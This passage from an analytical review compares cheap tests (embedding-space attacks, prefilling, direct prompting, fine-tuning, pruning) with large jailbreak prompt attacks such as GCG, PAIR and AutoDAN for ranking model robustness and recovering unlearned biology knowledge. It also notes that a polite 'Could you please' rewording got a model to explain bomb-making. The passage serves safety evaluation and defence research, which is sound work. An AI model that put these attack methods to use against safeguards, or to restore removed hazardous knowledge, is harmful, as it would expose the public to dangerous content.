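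| Cheap test | Success rates on the five models (%) | Rank correlation $r_s$ | Linear correlation $r_p$ | Models on which it bounds the prompt attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1, 2, 4, 60 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| B | 5, 15, 25, 35, 45 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 95, 100, 92, 98, 96 | 0.1 | 0 | 5 |

The rank correlation (Spearman's) is 1 whenever the two attacks put the models in the same order. The linear correlation (Pearson's) is 1 only if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. Test A is fine for choosing the safest model, but small differences in its rate correspond to huge differences in the prompt rate. Doubling test B's rate always gives the correct prompt rate, but the undoubled rate is always too low. Test C is useful only as an upper bound on the prompt rate.

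Easley and Farquhar's upper-bound claim concerns the last column. The large studies mostly report the two correlations, which don't test that claim.

### Seven million jailbreak attempts

Beyer and colleagues compared cheap tests with their large set of prompt attacks on 33 open models, using 300 harmful requests from AdvBench. For each request they tried:

- 250 suffixes from GCG, including the intermediate ones that most evaluators discard
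- 200 suffixes from AmpleGCG, a language model trained to write them
- 112 jailbreak templates written by people
- 100 prompts from AutoDAN, which evolves new jailbreaks from old ones
- 40 from BEAST, which builds a suffix from tokens the model itself considers likely
- 25 from PAIR, which has another model reword the request

That makes 727 prompts per request and about 7.2 million attempts in total. Each request takes 1,731 seconds on one high-end processor, so all 300 requests take about six days for a single model. The embedding-space attack takes about 25 minutes for all 300.

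Most of the models had fewer than about ten billion parameters. They included ordinary chat models, models with circuit breakers, and models trained against attacks on tokens, embeddings or internal states. A reply counted as a success only if two automated classifiers both flagged it as harmful. This comparison is cleaner than the one on the five versions of Gemma, where different judges graded the two attacks.

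Besides the embedding-space attack, Beyer and colleagues tested two other methods that take little compute. *Direct prompting* means sending the harmful request unchanged and checking whether the model complies. *Prefilling* means writing the start of a compliant reply and letting the model continue it. Some companies' APIs allow prefilling, so it can be a realistic attack as well as a test.

Across six model families, the rank correlations with the full set of prompt attacks were:

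| Cheap test | Spearman's $r_s$ | Kendall's $\tau$ | Pairs of models in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 0.94 | 0.83 | about 92% |
| Embedding-space attack | 0.90 | 0.73 | about 87% |
| Prefilling | 0.79 | 0.61 | about 81% |

Kendall's $\tau$ is the share of model pairs that both attacks put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. The last column gives the share in the same order, which is $(1+\tau)/2$ when there are no ties. The paper doesn't explicitly state which of the two lower rows belongs to which attack. The assignment here is based on the order in which the paper names the attacks and on its conclusion that prefilling was generally the weakest of the three.

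The embedding-space attack gets about one pair in seven wrong, and direct prompting about one in twelve. I wouldn't make much of this gap. Many of the models share a base model, so there are fewer independent comparisons than the number of models suggests. The reported correlations also changed slightly between versions of the paper. One abstract gives a rank correlation of 0.94 and a linear correlation of 0.87, while Beyer and colleagues' workshop abstract gives 0.97 and 0.86.

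In another experiment, Beyer and colleagues ranked versions of Llama 3 8B after different amounts of circuit-breaker training. Direct prompting also did at least as well as the other two tests here. The researchers call it significantly better in the main text, but describe all three tests as similar in the caption to the same results. Either way, nothing in these experiments suggests that an evaluator needs access to the embeddings just to rank models.

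### When plain requests stop being informative

Direct prompting works for ranking models despite its very low success rates. Across the six families, it generally succeeded on fewer than 5% of requests, except against models so weak that the prompt attacks succeeded on nearly every request. Like test A, it separates models by small differences near zero, which take many requests to measure.

Suppose a model complies with 2% of harmful requests when asked plainly. With 20 requests, the chance of seeing no successes is $0.98^{20}$, or 67%, so an evaluator would often score this model the same as one that never complies. With 300 requests, the chance is about 0.2%. Beyer and colleagues saw this in practice. Direct prompting ranked the models worse than the embedding-space attack did with fewer than 50 requests, but better with 50 or more.

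They expect the number of requests needed to grow as models become more robust, which follows from the same arithmetic. A model that complies with 0.2% of plain requests has a 55% chance of complying with none of 300. Evaluators who compare strong defences will mostly have models like this, and direct prompting will give them zero successes on one model after another.

Embedding-space attacks are poor at distinguishing between weakly defended models because they succeed on nearly every request. On Gemma 2 9B, for example, gradient difference and circuit breakers performed very differently under PEZ, but the embedding-space attack showed no difference between them. Direct prompting takes about a second per request and the embedding-space attack about five, so it makes sense to run both, using direct prompting to distinguish between weak models and the embedding-space attack to distinguish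 between strong ones.

### Predicting the rate itself

The embedding-space attack has a clearer advantage for estimating how often prompts would succeed. Among the Llama 3 8B variants, direct prompting had a linear correlation of 0.62 with the prompt attacks, lower than the other two tests, because several models had rates near zero. Its linear fit was also poor across families. The embedding-space attack and prefilling had higher linear correlations for any number of requests. The 0.87 in the abstract is therefore most likely the embedding-space attack's figure.

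How good a prediction is that? If the evaluator fits a straight line through the points, the typical error is

$$\sqrt{1 - r_p^2} = \sqrt{1 - 0.87^2} \approx 0.49$$

times the standard deviation of the prompt rates. So if prompt success rates vary between models with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the prediction is typically off by about 15. That's enough to tell a fragile model from a sturdy one, but not to certify that prompts succeed on less than 5% of requests.

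This error was measured on the same models used to fit the line. It would probably be larger for a new model, especially if its developers used an unfamiliar defence. A model whose defence protects only against odd vectors would fall far above the line, with a low embedding rate and a high prompt rate. Evaluators most need to catch such models, but we can't tell from 33 existing models how common they will be among future ones.

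The line also depends on the settings of the embedding-space attack, because more steps or a different optimiser can greatly raise the attack's success rate. Beyer and colleagues describe their settings for the other two low-compute tests but not for this one, so another evaluator can't simply read a prompt rate off the line in their plot. One configuration may also suit some models better than others and make the rest look safer than they are. *TamperBench* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on a model's weights and internal states, deals with this by searching for good settings for each pair of attack and model.

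Errors by the judges could push the results in either direction. With 727 prompts per request, if each harmless reply had an independent 0.1% chance of being labeled harmful by both classifiers, about half of all requests would count as broken on a model that never gave a harmful reply. Real errors aren't independent, and requiring two classifiers to agree reduces false positives, but the prompt rates may still be inflated.

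The correlation could also be inflated because the same classifiers graded the low-compute tests and the prompt attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* points out that models have distinct writing styles and that attacks distort their replies, and that the usual ways of validating judges ignore both. If a model's style causes the classifiers to overcount successful attacks, both of its rates rise together, which raises the correlation without reflecting how vulnerable the model is. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) argues that noise from small datasets, inconsistent methods and unreliable judging can sometimes make it impossible to compare attacks and defences fairly.

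These correlations don't test whether embedding-space attacks are an upper bound on prompt attacks, because they would be the same whether the embedding-space attack beat the prompt attacks on every model or on none.

### Sixty-five models with knowledge removed

Che and colleagues did look for an upper bound, mainly in a different task. They started from Llama 3 8B and used eight unlearning methods to remove its knowledge of dangerous biology. They then measured how much of that knowledge each attack brought back, using a multiple-choice biology test on which random guessing gets about 25%.

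They used five prompt attacks and six that tamper with the model. The tampering attacks perturb the model's embeddings or an inner layer, prune 15% of its weights, fine-tune it on harmless text, or fine-tune it on biology papers in one of two ways. Success with the embedding-space attack correlated with success with prompts, as did success with the inner-layer attack, pruning and fine-tuning on harmless text.

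This correlation calls for caution because most of the 65 models were successive checkpoints of the same few training runs. All the attacks may become harder or easier together as unlearning proceeds, so their results can correlate even if the attacks have little in common. Che and colleagues acknowledge that the points aren't independent and don't treat their p-values as formal tests. They also weighted each model by how well its unlearning had worked, which sensibly reduces the influence of models that could barely write.

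The same problem affects their finding that three factors explain 89% of the variation in success across all eleven attacks. In a talk about the same experiments, *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, Casper (2025) takes this as some evidence that different attacks exploit related mechanisms. That may be right, but if most of the models are snapshots of eight training runs, a few factors would explain much of the variation anyway.

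The UK AI Security Institute provided a harder test, using an attack that most of the team couldn't see. Correlations with this attack were weaker, and Che and colleagues still describe them as clear only for pruning and harmless fine-tuning, not for the embedding-space attack. When they also switched to a different biology test, the tampering attacks other than pruning and harmless fine-tuning gave them little information beyond the models' scores. Casper also singles out pruning as a possible stand-in for prompt attacks nobody has seen yet.

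It's a little surprising that the crudest interventions, pruning and harmless fine-tuning, held up best. They disturb the model without searching for anything harmful, and perhaps they measure how shallow the unlearning was, which would matter for almost any attack. An optimised attack also depends on how well its search suits the particular model.

### Does the embedding-space attack add anything to prompt attacks?

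Most evaluators will already have run some prompt attacks, so a more practical question is whether adding tampering attacks improves the prediction. Che and colleagues used linear regression to predict how successful the best prompt attack would be on each model from the results of a few other attacks. They held out one unlearning method at a time, so they always tested the regression on models whose unlearning method wasn't in the data used to fit it.

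With four predictors, including tampering attacks raised the correlation between predicted and actual success from 0.77 to 0.83. Among sets of three attacks, the combination of BEAST, PAIR and the embedding-space attack had the smallest error. The margin was very small, though, and by another measure of fit this set was the worst of the top five.

The error of that best set was 0.045, or 4.5 percentage points on the biology test if the figures are fractions, as their size suggests. Che and colleagues call these predictors very accurate, but an error of 4.5 points is hard to call small compared with the gains they were predicting. For five of the eight unlearning methods, the best prompt attack raised the score of the best checkpoint by only one or two points, and the largest gain was 14.

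The tampering attacks helped predict how well the best prompt attack did, but they didn't consistently help predict how prompt attacks did on average. The prompt attacks' success rates had correlations of 0.78 to 0.97 with each other, so an evaluator who wants to know how another ordinary prompt attack would do should probably run a prompt attack. Che and colleagues suggest that tampering attacks would be more useful for predicting the success of a new prompt attack that works differently from the existing ones. This is plausible, but the weaker correlations with the institute's attack don't support it much.

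### How conservative, and how loose?

Fine-tuning was the tampering attack that almost always did at least as well as prompts, on 64 of the 65 models. The price of this reliability is that the estimate can be far too high. These are the biology scores for the original model and for the best checkpoint from five of the unlearning methods:

| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
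|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 8B | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| Circuit breakers | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| RMU (scrambles internal states on dangerous topics) | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| ELM (trains the model to write as if ignorant) | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| TAR (trains against fine-tuning attacks) | 28% | 29% | 36% |

With circuit breakers, the best prompt attack gained two points and the best tampering attack gained forty. An evaluator relying on the tampering result would conclude that the unlearning had achieved almost nothing, even though none of the five prompt attacks could undo it. The tampering results also give the wrong ranking of methods against prompt attacks, since prompts recovered more from RMU than from circuit breakers, while tampering recovered less.

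The prompt attacks may have been too weak. Che and colleagues looked for additions that would work on every question, to avoid forcing answers, whereas a real attacker can tailor a prompt to each one. They changed PAIR, which normally rewrites the whole request, to produce a single suffix for all questions. Tailored prompts might narrow the gap, and might also beat fine-tuning on more than one model.

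The first row contains a counterexample to the bound. On the original model, the best prompt attack scored 75% and the best of all six tampering attacks scored 71%. The embedding-space attack was one of those six, so it scored at least four points below the best prompt attack. It wasn't an ideal attack, because it could change only one introductory line, by a limited amount, and had to work for every question. But Che and colleagues used this version's results for prediction.

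This model had lost no knowledge for an attack to restore. In the jailbreak experiment, the only model on which prompts beat fine-tuning also had no safeguard to remove, because its developer had trained it to comply with everything. Perhaps tampering attacks give conservative estimates mainly when there is a safeguard to undo. This does not seem to hold for embedding-space attacks, though, because PAIR beat Zou and colleagues' attack on two defended versions of Mistral.

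Casper concludes from the fine-tuning results that fine-tuning is at least as good as any other way of bringing out a harmful capability, and that resistance to it could support a safety case even for models whose weights stay private. He also says that the most resistant models withstand only dozens of training examples. If so, almost every current model would fail a fine-tuning test, so the test can't help anyone choose between defences. Embedding-space attacks give a less reliable upper bound, but some models do resist them.

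### Nine models and no clear pattern

For jailbreaks, Che and colleagues had only nine models, all variants of Llama 3 8B. They found no clear evidence of a correlation between tampering attacks and the best prompt attack. But with nine models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant by the usual test, so they could easily have missed a moderately strong one. They did find a correlation between tampering attacks and Haize Labs' multi-turn attack, but it is also uncertain because it rests on the same nine models.

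So this result doesn't really contradict Beyer and colleagues, who tested more than three times as many models with a much larger set of prompts. For jailbreaks, their study is the better evidence that embedding-space results give some information about how prompt attacks will perform.

### Training on embeddings, testing on tokens

Some evidence comes from training models to resist embedding-space attacks and then testing whether they also resist jailbreak prompts. Unlike a correlation between existing models, this shows what happens when a developer deliberately changes one kind of robustness.

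Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, introduced a method called continuous adversarial training, or CAT. At each training step, an embedding-space attack looks for small changes $\delta$ to the embeddings of a harmful request $x$ that make a harmful reply $\hat y$ more likely. The model then trains on the altered request by minimising

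$$-\log f_\theta(y \mid x + \delta) \;+\; \log f_\theta(\hat y \mid x + \delta) \;-\; \log f_\theta(y_u \mid x_u)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to a reply, $y$ is a refusal, and $x_u$ and $y_u$ come from ordinary helpful conversations. The loss falls when the refusal becomes more likely, the harmful reply becomes less likely, and the model's ordinary replies stay good. The CAPO variant replaces the ordinary conversations with a penalty for moving too far from the model's original behaviour.

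The attack runs for ten steps and can move each token's embedding by at most 5% to 10% of the typical embedding length, depending on the model. Two unrelated vectors of equal length are about 1.4 lengths apart, so the attack stays very close to the original request and hardly ever comes near another token. Its results therefore can't set an upper bound on what jailbreak prompts can do.

Training models against embedding-space attacks still made them more robust to jailbreak prompts. Xhonneux and colleagues trained five models with two to seven billion parameters and tested them against the prompt attacks GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN. Their CAT method made all five considerably more robust on average. When they fine-tuned Gemma with their CAPO method but left out the embedding-space attack, robustness didn't improve, so CAPO's gains on that model came from the attack and not from fine-tuning alone.

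On the chat model Zephyr, training against embedding-space attacks with CAT protected better against PAIR's reworded requests than training against GCG suffixes with R2D2. PAIR succeeded on 10% of requests after CAT and 40% after R2D2, although R2D2 had trained on tokens that a user could type and used roughly 300 times as much computation.

Xhonneux and colleagues also compared several versions of Gemma trained with CAPO and found a correlation of 0.99 between the losses of the embedding-space attack and of GCG. They suggest that embedding-space attacks could make it possible to evaluate robustness with less computation. But a correlation of 0.99 with their reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that they compared only about four models, all trained from the same base model with the same defence but different settings. Prediction is easiest across models this similar, so the result is weak evidence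 about whether an evaluator can use embedding-space attacks to compare two unrelated defences.

### Prompts that still get through

Training against embedding attacks didn't protect the models from every prompt attack. After CAT, PAIR still succeeded often against Phi-3-Mini and Mistral 7B. No attack in the main tests succeeded against the CAPO version of Phi-3-Mini, but those tests used only 40 requests. An attack with a true success rate of 7% would fail on all 40 about one time in twenty.

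Xhonneux and colleagues found a much simpler weakness while chatting with their models and with the R2D2 model. A request the models refused as a command could succeed if it began "Could you please". R2D2 explained how to build a bomb when asked politely, even though it refused a command to tell a story. Nearly all the harmful requests in the training data were commands, such as "Tell me" or "Give instructions".

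A polite rewording takes no optimisation, but it changes the length of the prompt and moves many embeddings much further than the limit used in training. An evaluator who tested these models only with small perturbations of the original commands would have found them robust and missed their weakness to rewording. The more closely a test resembles the training attack, the more likely it is to overlook failures that a different kind of prompt would expose. The same caution applies to AdLIRA's results.

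One response is to train on both kinds of attack. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) combines prompt attacks with embedding perturbations during training, on the grounds that training on embedding perturbations alone often leaves models open to a variety of real prompts. Dékány and colleagues count a defence as failing on a request if at least one of several attacks succeeds. This is stricter than scoring each attack separately, because a defence can do well against each one and still fail on most requests when an attacker can choose between them. By this measure, MixAT models failed on fewer than 20% of requests, and models with earlier defences failed on more than 50%.

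Prompt attacks also keep improving. Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) describe one, IHO, that does considerably better than earlier methods even against circuit breakers combined with a separate detector, without being adapted to that defence. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks had already shown that a low attack success rate on a fixed set of prompts can be poor evidence that a defence is robust.

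Each of these improvements raises the prompt rate for some models while leaving their embedding rates unchanged. The increase usually differs between models because a new attack exploits a weakness that only some defences have. If the increase were the same for every model, the ranking would not change and the evaluator could correct the predictions by adding a constant. The 2025 correlations measure how well an embedding-space attack predicts the prompt attacks of 2025. To keep using them, an evaluator has to rerun the resource-intensive prompt attacks on at least a few models whenever a much better prompt attack appears.
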